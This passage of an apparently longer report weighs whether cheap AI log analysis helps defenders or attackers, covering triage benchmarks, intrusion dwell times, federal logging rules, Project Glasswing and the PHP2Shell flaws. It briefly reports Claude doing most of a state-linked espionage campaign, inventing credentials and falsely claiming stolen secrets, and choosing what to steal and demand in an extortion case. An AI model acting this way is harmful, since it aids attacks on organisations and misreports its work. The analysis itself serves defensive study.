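A newer or larger model does not necessarily perform better. Qwen3.5 9B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, matched GPT-4.1 when the researchers used it in their design. GPT-OSS 120B, more than ten times larger, missed 39 percent of the attacks in the same design.

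The design could save staff a lot of work. It wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2 percent, and cost about 11 cents per alert. The research facility in the previous section had nearly 14,000 alerts a day left after automatic blocking, or about 1,500 for each of its nine staff. At the same rates, the agents would cost about $1,500 a day and escalate about 160 false alarms, or about 18 per person. The facility's alerts are quite different from those in the test, so the real numbers could be much worse.

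### Too much suspicion

Models that receive the logs directly tend to make the opposite mistake, flagging harmless activity as an attack. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on the logs of 51 attack and harmless scenarios, cut into pieces. Some of the researchers also work at Google. In the triage task, every model recognized all five attacks from a public military research dataset, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 80 percent of that dataset's harmless pieces, while GPT-5 flagged 8 percent. A model got credit for finding an attack if it flagged just one piece of it, so flagging everything would have given a perfect hit rate. Unusual file names and bursts of activity seemed to set off many of the false alarms.

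The models also did much better on some tasks than on others. In the same dataset, every model detected both data thefts, but the best one detected only 7 of 19 cases in which an intruder moved to another machine.

Messier logs make false alarms more common. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, found attacks in the logs of individual computers. On the easiest group of datasets, their average precision was 89 percent and their false alarm rate was 0.008 percent. On a noisier group, precision fell to 61 percent and the false alarm rate rose to 0.128 percent. In a log of 100,000 harmless events, that means 128 false flags instead of 8.

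The researchers had cut each log to the period of a known attack plus an equal stretch before and after it. A record holder that doesn't yet know about an attack can't do that, so it would have to read far more harmless records for each harmful one. This would lower precision further, by the base-rate arithmetic in the previous section.

A model that correctly identifies an attack may still be wrong about how far the attack got, and a failed attempt calls for a very different response from a successful theft. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web request containing a command to print a server's list of accounts. The web log shows that the request arrived and that the server replied normally. Only the computer's own log shows that the command ran, and only the network traffic shows that the list went back to the attacker.

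Wang and colleagues prepared 216 such bundles of evidence from 29 simulated attacks. Models had to decide whether each bundle showed preparation, execution or a result, or had too little evidence to tell. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models, with 44.44 percent correct, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Two human reviewers agreed on 92 percent of the bundles before discussing their differences, so the categories are clear enough for people to apply fairly consistently.

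All eight models named a definite stage in at least half of the cases where the evidence was insufficient. They also missed more than half of the cases with visible results. Even when the answer was correct, the reasoning met the researchers' standard only 42 percent of the time for Sonnet, compared with 82 percent for GPT-5.4.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the evidence was arranged. On 96 of the bundles, GPT-5.4 got 27 percent right from the full, unorganized records and 29 percent from a shortened list. When the researchers linked each web request to its programs and network connections, leaving the shortened evidence otherwise unchanged, the score rose to 50 percent. A record holder with disconnected systems, like those that Unit 42 found, may therefore gain more from linking its records than from buying a better model. But to make those links, the researchers collected extra information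 during the simulated attacks that an ordinary company may not have recorded.

### In working security teams

Much less evidence has been published from live use. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. The group included analysts, engineers, managers and people who stage test attacks, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarizing threat news. A majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analyzing incidents, because the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the particular organization. They attributed this less to the models than to their own organizations, which were not ready to use them. Many still wanted to adopt the technology and felt competition left them little choice.

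The interviews cover 16 months of rapid progress, so some of these opinions concern models that are now well out of date. They also record what people think of the tools, not how many attacks the tools miss. The daily-use figures from *ADR* in the previous section don't measure missed attacks either, because they cover only the sessions that the system passed to analysts.

The practitioners worried more about missed attacks than about false alarms, the traditional complaint in this work. They expected attacks to be missed as people came to rely too heavily on the models. The interviewers had included over-reliance in a list of five risks to discuss, so it is hard to know how many practitioners would have raised it themselves.

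They are probably right to worry, because when attacks are rare, an agent that misses many of them is still almost always right to close an alert. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, the simplest design missed 40 percent of the attacks, yet it was right about roughly 92 percent of the alerts it closed. If only 1 alert in 10,000 were real, the same miss rate would leave about one attack in every 25,000 closed alerts. An analyst who checked a hundred closed alerts a week would probably find no mistakes for years, and would reasonably stop checking. Simbian's figure of 95 percent accuracy is likewise of little use without the number of missed attacks, since at that rate an agent that closed every alert would be right 99.99 percent of the time. A team could learn the miss rate much faster by staging attacks on its own network and counting how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes.

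## What intrusion logs leave out

In most of the tests in the previous section, the models received a log that recorded the attack. An intruder in a real network can often choose machines that log very little, or stay until the log holder has deleted the records of the break-in. A more accurate model is little help in either case.

### Devices that nobody monitors

Companies usually monitor their computers with software that records which programs each machine runs and raises alerts. This software doesn't work on many other devices, including the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways at the edge of a network, and it is often incompatible with hypervisors, which run many virtual computers on one physical machine. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response firm Mandiant, describes intruders who do nearly everything from such devices, including exploring the network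 and stealing data. According to Mandiant, these devices also have little storage, and a routine restart can destroy the evidence. Some intruders use a device's own traffic-recording function to collect passwords that pass through it.

If an intruder collects Ms. Ortiz's password this way, the theft may leave no record. The later login leaves a record, but it shows her account and the correct password.

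Evidence missing from one log may be in another. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intruders who took over the server that manages a company's virtual computers. They copied the machines that held the network's passwords and extracted files from the copies. The originals probably had security software, but it never ran on the copies because the intruders didn't switch them on. The management server still logged the copying. In one published excerpt, the copying of a machine called DC01 begins at 03:37, and the intruder deletes the copy at 04:05.

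Other machines may also record what an unmonitored device does. A firewall can log its connections to the internet, and a Windows server can log its attempts to sign in. Yoder and colleagues advise treating most such activity as suspicious, because these devices should rarely do either. An AI could search the logs for this activity cheaply, but it would need a list of the devices and their addresses. The researchers say organizations often have a poor inventory of such equipment and leave it out of their central logs. The coverage problem is therefore partly evidence that nobody has read and partly evidence that nobody collected.

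Intruders also destroy records. Mandiant has seen them clear system logs and disguise changes to files, which can make it nearly impossible to work out what they stole. It recommends immediately sending a copy of each log to a central server, so that the copy remains if an intruder wipes the original. It also recommends raising an alert when a log stops unexpectedly, since an intruder may have turned logging off.

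### Intrusions that outlast the logs

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder hidden remote access. Starting in March 2025, Mandiant investigated its use against American law firms, software providers and other companies, and attributed the campaign to groups with suspected links to China. The intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. That average covers only intrusions that somebody found, and a few very long ones could raise it considerably.

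Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. A company that discovers an intruder on day 393 and keeps 90 days of logs has lost the logs of the first 303 days, including those of the break-in. In many of the BRICKSTORM cases, Yoder and colleagues could not establish how the intruders got in because the logs had expired. Such a company may have to assume the worst about what the intruders took, and tell its customers so.

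Retention matters less to a holder that reads its logs as they arrive, because an AI that flags a break-in on the first day doesn't need year-old logs. But some records look suspicious only once people know what to look for. Yoder and colleagues published their list of recommended searches on September 24, 2025. An intruder who had been inside for 393 days by then would have arrived in late August 2024, but a company with 90 days of logs could search back only to late June 2025. The company might still catch the intruder, who was still active, but it probably couldn't tell how they got in.

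Cheap AI analysis makes old logs more useful in such cases, because a holder could search its whole archive again each time someone described a new intrusion method. In the BRICKSTORM cases, the holder would have to search for methods rather than known malware samples or control addresses, because the intruders did not reuse these from one victim to the next. This supports the economists' prediction that cheaper analysis raises the value of data, but the holder gains only if it has kept its logs.

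### More intrusions found, but later

Mandiant's figures for 2025 seem to point in opposite directions. Victims found more of the intrusions themselves, yet the median dwell time rose.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim found the intrusion first | 43% | 52% |
| Outside party told the victim | 43% | 34% |
| Attacker told the victim, as in a ransom demand | about 14% | 14% |
| Median dwell time | 11 days | 14 days |
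| Espionage groups, as a share of all attacker groups | 8% | 16% |
| Financially motivated groups, as a share of all attacker groups | 55% | 41% |

Mandiant thinks the rise in median dwell time is probably due to the number of cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The median was 122 days for each of these two types of case.

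In an invented example, a firm investigates 100 intrusions a year. Ten are long espionage cases, and the dwell times of the other 90 are spread evenly between 0 and 20 days. The median dwell time for all 100 is about 11 days. If the next year has 30 long cases and 70 short ones with the same spread, the median rises to about 14 days, although no type of intruder has become harder to find. But if long cases rise only from 8 to 16, in line with the espionage figures, the median rises by about one day. Espionage may therefore not explain the whole change, although Mandiant's percentages count groups, not cases, and leave out the IT workers.

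Better detection could also raise the dwell-time figure. A team that finally uncovers a two-year-old intrusion adds a very long case to that year's data. Mandiant released a free scanner for BRICKSTORM in 2025, and each old infection it exposed would have made dwell times look worse.

Press coverage reposted on longform.social gives a median time to discovery of 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outside party told them. Outsiders may tend to find the intrusions that are hardest to see from inside, so this difference doesn't prove that victims are faster.

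The IT workers use accounts their employer gave them, so its logs may record everything they do, unlike activity on the unmonitored devices. But as long as they do the work they were hired for, their records look much like those of any other remote employee, so Lohn's mathematical limit applies.

All these figures come from Mandiant's investigations, so they depend on who hired the firm that year. A well-publicized campaign may bring in more clients who fear they are victims of it. Mandiant's parent company also sells security products. Unlike some of Verizon's early figures, the 52 percent does not measure log reading, because a victim may also find an intrusion when an employee notices something odd.

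### A log that cost extra

In May and June 2023, a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts in Microsoft's cloud. It reached the inboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds* reports that the group stole about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major incidents, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its corporate culture gave security too little priority.

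The State Department noticed suspicious email activity on June 15, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. The next day, "Big Yellow Taxi," a detection rule its staff had written, raised several alerts. The rule analyzed the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes. The security blog Shostack + Friends quotes the Board's explanation that the department could use this log only because it had bought Microsoft's G5 license, which included a premium auditing service. Customers without that service could not see the log.

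The analysis in this case was a single custom rule, so reading the log already took little effort. Access to the log cost money, and even an excellent AI would not have helped a customer search it if their license left it out. The case also makes it harder to say who holds the records, because the company that ran the email system decided which ones its customers could search.

Microsoft tested free expanded logging with a handful of federal agencies in 2024 and eventually offered it to all of them, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Microsoft's pricing was therefore at least part of the barrier.

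### The cost of keeping everything

Federal agencies were already required to collect such logs. After the SolarWinds intrusions, in which attackers reached government networks through a software supplier, the White House budget office issued a logging rule, M-21-31, titled *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). It required agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cheaper "cold" storage. Agencies had to keep complete copies of network traffic, which take up far more space, for only 72 hours. For Microsoft's cloud, the rule specified audit logs with advanced features. Agencies had until August 2023 to meet all the requirements.

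The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only 3 of 23 agencies had reached the required logging level by the deadline. Another 3 had reached the basic level, and GAO rated the other 17 "not effective." That rating doesn't mean they kept no logs, because it includes agencies that met some but not all of the most critical requirements. Ten of the 17 gave no new date for complying, according to FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards*. Agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical problems with logging and limits on sharing threat information.

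The budget office withdrew the rule in May 2026. Its director wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs for at least a year, searchable for the first 6 months. The old rule would have preserved the first records of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, which lasts four weeks longer than the new one-year minimum.

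The new rule also allows gaps in coverage. Agencies must reach its "advanced" level by the summer of 2027. At that level, a system needs 90 percent of its devices in the inventory and logs from 90 percent of those, so logs from 81 percent of all devices could be enough. The missing 19 percent might include the edge devices that organizations tend to leave off their inventories. The rule is inconsistent about retention, too. Vought sets a minimum of six months of searchable logs, but the advanced level requires only three months, and the level that requires six has no deadline.

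In CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026), former Biden administration official Nick Leiserson warned that withdrawing the old rule before the new guidance was ready gave agencies a reason to go six months or more without budgeting for logging. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published that guidance in August.

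This history counts against the claim that only reading logs was expensive, but the costs of storing and reading them are hard to separate. Whether a log has "clear utility" depends partly on whether anyone can read it, and Federal News Network reports that agencies needed advanced AI tools to make sense of what they had collected. Searchable storage also costs more than an archive because it lets people read the data quickly.

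Suppose a company records a billion 500-byte events a day, or half a terabyte, and pays $100 per terabyte a month for searchable storage and $5 for cold storage. Once the archive is full, storage would cost about $19,600 a month under the old federal schedule and about $9,600 under the new minimum. Running a simple detector on the same events would cost about $9 a month at Canale's estimated rate. Having Claude Opus 4.6 hunt through them would cost more than $3 million at its rate in the threat-hunting test.

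Storage is therefore almost the entire cost for a company that uses simple detectors, but less than 1 percent of the cost for one that has a language model read everything. As models become cheaper to run, storage will make up a larger share of the total. Holders can reduce storage costs by moving older records out of searchable storage. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), CISA's guidance recommends this kind of sorting and warns that putting every log into one analysis platform becomes costly and brittle as volume grows.

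### A hand-off in 22 seconds

Log holders often have months to respond to espionage, if they can see the intruder. Criminals may leave plenty of records but much less time to respond. Often, one group tricks an employee into installing malware, for instance through a fake browser update, and a second group uses that access for ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the first group's break-in and the hand-off to the second fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial infection instead of selling the access later.

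The 22 seconds measure how soon the second group has access. Mandiant notes that the group can use that access on its own schedule, so any damage may come much later. The 2022 figure probably included the time it took to find a buyer, so the drop doesn't mean that intruders work a thousand times faster. Only 10 percent of all the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an earlier compromise, though the share among ransomware cases was 30 percent, up from 15 percent in 2024. Unit 42's figure of 72 minutes, for the fastest quarter of data thefts, is a better guide to how long a holder has in a fast attack.

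The quicker hand-off still makes minor alerts more important. When the hand-off took 8 hours, a security team could leave a routine malware alert until the afternoon. Mandiant now advises teams to treat such alerts as high priority and remove the malware before the second group starts work. Teams that do this will have to investigate many more alerts urgently, and most will probably turn up nothing serious. AI could do much of this investigation, and software could disconnect an infected machine within seconds.

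But automatic responses also act on false alarms. CISA's guidance, as Help Net Security describes it, keeps human review for actions with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences. Disconnecting one laptop may not need approval, but shutting down a payroll server probably would. Log holders can therefore respond fastest where a mistake would do little harm, and a person may still have to approve the steps that protect the most important systems.

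A quick response may not end an intrusion either. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders installed another copy of the backdoor after the victim had begun investigating, and set it not to contact them until a date months in the future.

### Organizations that can't keep up

Many organizations would struggle to act on a correct warning even if they had weeks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a 2025 paper by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, calls them "trailing-edge organizations." They depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install security updates. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing these updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The first figure may overstate the problem, since a small business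 whose computers update automatically may see no need for a written policy.

The paper's main example is Equifax, an American credit bureau. In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, which circulated the warning and patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers began using the flaw in May and had taken records on about 148 million Americans by the time Equifax noticed the unusual traffic in late July.

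Cheap log analysis might well have shortened those eleven weeks, but it would not have made Equifax act on what it already knew. Years earlier, an audit had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax installed patches and had recommended that it keep an accurate inventory of its systems and automate patching. Equifax did not carry out the recommendations in time, and still relied on employees to know which software ran where. Incomplete inventories also caused trouble in the BRICKSTORM cases, where companies had lost track of the devices they needed to monitor.

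Murphy and Stone think such neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. There were too few skilled attackers to reach every weak company, so most escaped serious harm, and security spending tended to rise only after an attack. They expect AI to remove this protection by making attacks cheaper, and they expect many organizations to invest in security only after suffering substantial damage. Their evidence is stronger on past neglect than on how firms will respond to a new threat, because their two main cases, Equifax and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, both date from 2017.

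Lohn's point about small organizations without round-the-clock staff suggests that organizations that lag in security also have a lot to gain from AI. An outside provider could use AI to read the logs of thousands of small firms. But some of those firms may not collect the logs, and the provider would need access to them and permission to disconnect machines. Someone would still have to fix the weakness that let the intruder in.

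Repairs can be slow even under government orders. In February 2026, CISA told federal civilian agencies to replace edge devices that no longer receive security updates. It gave them a year to remove those already past their support deadlines, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. An agency that finds an intruder on such a device can remove the intruder at once, but the flaw remains until the agency replaces the device or stops using it.

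## What cheap analysis gives attackers

The intruders who broke into Equifax used a flaw that the developers of Apache Struts had publicly announced, so they did not need Equifax's logs to find a way in. Even if outsiders can't normally read a company's records, that alone does not establish the fourth premise, that attackers gain less from cheap analysis, because they have plenty of other material to read.

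Much of what attackers can analyze is public. Companies build their systems partly from open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, and a flaw in a popular component exposes every organization that uses it. Attackers can also analyze files they have stolen and get hold of the security products that companies buy to catch them.

### Studying the defender's tools

Security software on a company's computers often has to decide immediately whether a program looks malicious, so part of its decision logic is stored on those computers. In *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, Justin Elze (2026) describes how the security consultancy TrustedSec used language models to study five commercial products of this kind. Work that used to take skilled engineers weeks took days, although people still had to check the results. Elze gives no figures on how many more intrusions succeed because of this kind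 of analysis.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a product flags 80 percent of the intruders who know nothing about it, and that the company's own rules, which run on a central server, flag half of all intruders. If the two make independent mistakes, together they flag 90 percent. If intruders learned to avoid the product, only the company's own rules would flag them, and the figure would drop to 50 percent, even though the product's score in its maker's tests would stay the same.

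Elze advises companies to collect the raw events that such a product records even when it raises no alert, and to write their own rules for them. This part of the advice favors whoever holds the logs, because an attacker can obtain the product but would have to break into the company to get its rules or history. The makers of these products can also run the same analysis, and with better information, because they have the source code. Elze thinks they still fall behind because a fix takes weeks or quarters to pass through testing and reach every customer, while an attacker can use a discovery within days.

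### Whoever sees most of the target

The best-known argument that defenders will eventually have the advantage rests on this kind of information. In *Who Will AI Help More—Attackers or Defenders?* (2023), Daniel Miessler argues that whoever sees the most about the target, and can keep it in mind, will find its weaknesses fastest. People inside the organization know what its applications do and which ones matter. Miessler still expected attackers to lead for three to five years, because defenders did not yet have AI that understood their own networks, users and policies. Once defenders had it, he expected attackers would always have older and poorer information than they did.

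Miessler published this forecast on July 21, 2023, so the change should come between July 2026 and July 2028. Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, reposted its conclusion in October 2025 with the comment "I agree," and anyone who counts from that date will place the change more than two years too late. Miessler calls the range a guess and applies it only to the fastest-moving organizations. He expects the attacker to keep the advantage wherever the defender doesn't run such an AI.

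In September 2026, two months after the earliest of those dates, Miessler added a note to the post saying that attackers still had the edge and that the biggest reason was the bureaucracy defenders have to work within. In 2023 he had blamed the technology. If the new explanation is right, better models alone will not close the gap, and the weak point is the fifth premise, the holder's ability to act.

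Some evidence suggests that inside knowledge helps. The security company Aikido analyzed 1,000 tests in which AI tried, with permission, to break into customers' systems. According to daily.dev's summary, tests with the full source code found seven times as many critical problems as tests with partial access. Customers who hand over all their code may differ from those who don't, so the code may not explain the whole difference. Defenders of open-source software don't have this advantage, because attackers have the code too.

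Inside a network, the defender's advantage is more secure. Lohn observes that an intruder who looks around risks discovery, and getting a full picture of a network takes a lot of looking. The owner can scan every machine each night and copy the results to one place. An intruder who did the same would produce a burst of unusual connections and a large transfer of data. AI might reduce the amount an intruder has to take by picking out the few files worth stealing, but the intruder's tools would still have to open the other files to rule them out, and the victim's logs may record that.

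Splunk's *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics* also argues that every minute inside a network puts the intruder at risk, since the defender needs to intervene successfully only once. But it adds that AI agents can carry out a whole attack in minutes. An intruder who finishes before anyone reads the log risks little by leaving obvious traces in it.

### Who can afford mistakes

Attackers may also gain more from the same model because they can put up with its errors. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, an undated personal post by a security practitioner, gives the example of an attacker who asks a model for twenty options, throws away nineteen and edits the best one. A defender who gets a wrong answer may disconnect the wrong machine or miss an intrusion.

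The simplest version of this is a matter of probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 5 percent chance per attempt, 50 attempts succeed at least once 92 percent of the time. But this assumes that failures cost nothing. Suppose instead that the defender notices each failed attempt with probability d, and shuts the attacker out when it does. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts, is then

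p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)].

The chance falls from about 34 percent when d is 10 percent to below 10 percent when d is 50 percent. How many errors an attacker can risk therefore depends on how well the defender reads its logs. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of a program faces a d of zero and can fail as often as the budget allows, but the same attacker guessing passwords on a monitored network risks detection with each wrong guess.

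A campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 involved errors of this sort. According to Anthropic, a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organizations, and the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude sometimes made up credentials, and it sometimes claimed to have extracted secrets that were public. The false secrets would have wasted a little of the spies' time. Made-up credentials are riskier for them, because trying one produces a failed login in the victim's log.

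Caleb Withers argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, partly because automated security tools needed little computing. The most capable models need much more, Withers writes, and a defender may be unable to afford them for everything it has to protect, while an attacker can spend the same money on one part of it. If a thorough review costs $2,000 per program, a company would pay $1 million to review 500 programs, while an attacker who finds a usable flaw in the fifth would have spent $10,000.

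This calculation changes when 10,000 companies use the same program, because a single review can protect all of them, provided that somebody pays for it and the companies install the fix. Withers's argument is strongest for software and settings that only one organization has, which are also the hardest for an outsider to see.

The personal post, despite its title, predicts that defenders will benefit in the long run, because they control the sensors and can check a model's suggestions against their own records before acting. *For the first time in 30 years*, a blog post by the security vendor Upwind, reports that the veteran researcher Mikko Hypponen told an audience that defenders are already ahead.

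### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so dangerous that it offered the model first to selected organizations so they could secure their software. The program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits.

The research group Epoch AI reviews the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. The group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Only one of the benchmarks was explicitly about defense, and it tested how well models write detection rules from reports on attacks,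 so the index gives very little evidence of how well the model reads logs.

The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But it could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit. The reason is that the simulated networks had no security team and a model lost no points for setting off alerts, according to a passage from the institute's paper that a commenter quoted in *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a Hacker News thread posted by dgavey. The tests therefore measured what an attacker could do to a victim who never looks at the logs, which means that d in the formula above was zero throughout.

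Glasswing's record of finding flaws looks impressive at first. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws publicly listed was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. An organization that used to publish 10 a month would have published about 24 in April and 36 in May. Palo Alto Networks, one of the participants, said the latest models did the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

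Epoch AI doubts that the results are due to the model alone, since participants also spent far more than before on looking for flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already examined its code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI does see a practical gain in sorting flaws. The model generally raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious, so people need less time to check its work.

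Glasswing therefore probably helped defenders find flaws before outsiders with the same model could. It is harder to tell whether it made their customers safer, because the public lists count reported flaws, and these may remain on thousands of machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Attackers can also learn where to look from the published flaws. Epoch AI expects that if such capabilities became widely available, organizations would have to install patches much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

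### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two PHP flaws that headlines called PHP2Shell tested how quickly software could be repaired. PHP is an open-source programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws could, under certain conditions, let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

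PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an audit in 2024. Jonathan Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the developers knew of no way to use it to run code and could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software, so the work kept stalling. Then the security firm Calif used AI to help build working exploits and reported the flaws on August 11, 2026. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. The fix became the foundation's top priority and came out on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report.

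Cheap analysis of the code unexpectedly helped the defenders here by showing that the flaws could be exploited. Part of the problem was already documented, but nobody had shown how serious it was. The demonstration did more to get the flaws fixed than the original audit had.

Keeping the secret for 71 days was hard. Rumors spread two days before the release, and Calif published a revealing video by mistake. The foundation says that the software company Chainguard shipped the patch early, which let attackers study it while other users were still waiting. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Kevin Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempt to use the flaws on October 17. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Ionut Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release.

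Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with this, since the first known attempt came two months after Calif's report, but they don't rule out earlier attacks that left no record or that nobody looked for. Zack Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks some highly skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently.

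*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* warns that defenders can no longer count on gaining time by withholding the details of a flaw. The PHP case supports this only in part, because the details stayed mostly secret for ten weeks, long enough for the biggest web hosts to prepare. But if four teams could find the same flaws within months, an attacker with similar tools could have found them too.

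The feared wave of break-ins did not come in the first week. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that a network of sensors, some of them deliberately vulnerable, logged 209,276 attempts to use the flaws and 2 successes between October 21 and 28. Both successes came from the same address. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, another researcher's decoys, set up to be easy targets, recorded 35 successes by October 26. Unit 42 had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency but withdrew the claim when it could not confirm how the intruders got in.

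Two days later, Ann-Marie Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that China-linked hackers had used PHP2Shell to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network linked to the US government. In December, Alissa Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still asked whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. Whittaker credits both the coordinated repair and luck, because the flaws were hard to use. The effects of the two are hard to separate, and the luck may be temporary, since the head of Trail of Bits has described an unreleased exploit that works on ordinary server configurations.

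Even after the release, about half of the vulnerable systems may never be repaired, according to an estimate from Cisco Talos, a security research group, cited by Greig. On November 19, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, and one of those fixes completed the earlier repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

Logs played little part in finding the flaws, but they could help afterward. On October 21, a company that kept 90 days of logs could search back to July 23, before Calif's report. GreyNoise counted an attack as successful when the web server began running operating-system commands, which ordinary server monitoring software can record. Firewalls often can't run such software, so owners of the 24 compromised firewalls may have had much less to search.

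### When the attacker holds the records

An attacker can exploit a flaw in public code without seeing the victim's logs. The attacker needs to know only that the victim runs the software, and can often learn this from outside or try every address. Against such attacks, the defender's private knowledge helps mainly with repair, by showing which machines have the flaw, but many companies lack the inventory they would need to do this.

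Other attacks depend on information the victim holds. An extortionist wants to know which files would embarrass a company and how much it can pay. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* recounts a case, reported by Anthropic in August 2025, in which a criminal let Claude decide what to steal and how much money to demand. Spies want the contents of the files for their own sake. Both have to take the data first, and the victim's monitoring might detect them.

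After the theft, that risk is gone, because attackers can read the copy on their own machines as often as they like without adding to the victim's logs. The hackers who took about 60,000 emails from the State Department in 2023 would have needed some 2,000 hours to read them at two minutes each, or about a year of one person's work. At an assumed price of one cent per email, a model could read them all for $600. Cheap AI helps a thief with a stolen copy as much as it helps the original record holder, since both have more records than people can easily read.

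Stolen files lose much of their value for moving around inside the victim's network, because passwords change, employees leave, and the thief can't see how the victim responds. They lose far less of their value for blackmail or espionage. Cheap AI analysis may also make it worthwhile to go back to data stolen years ago that nobody had time to sort.

A larger archive is also more useful to a thief, which complicates the case for keeping more logs for longer. A thief with a year of stolen login records could see that Ms. Ortiz often works nights and infer that nobody is likely to question a login from her account at 02:17.

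## Payment fraud: many labeled records and an opponent who adapts

Banks have used software to read payment records since the 1990s, which makes card fraud the longest-running test of whether cheap analysis favors the record holder. Banks also get an unusually steady supply of labeled fraud because customers dispute payments they didn't make, whereas most security teams have few confirmed attacks to learn from.

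In Britain, criminals stole about a third less per £100 of card spending in 2025 than in 2016. But they took nearly as much again by persuading customers to send the money themselves, and these payments can look entirely normal in a bank's records.

### One payment, from approval to dispute

The table of sample records includes a $312.50 purchase at an electronics store, for which someone typed in the number of the card ending 4821. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a working European system would handle such a payment.

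The first checks take a few milliseconds. The terminal queries the card company's server to check that the card is active and the account has enough money. Simple rules then block obvious fraud, such as a purchase from an insecure website. These rules don't use the customer's history, because they must be quick and rarely stop an honest customer. The payment passes, and the store gets its approval.

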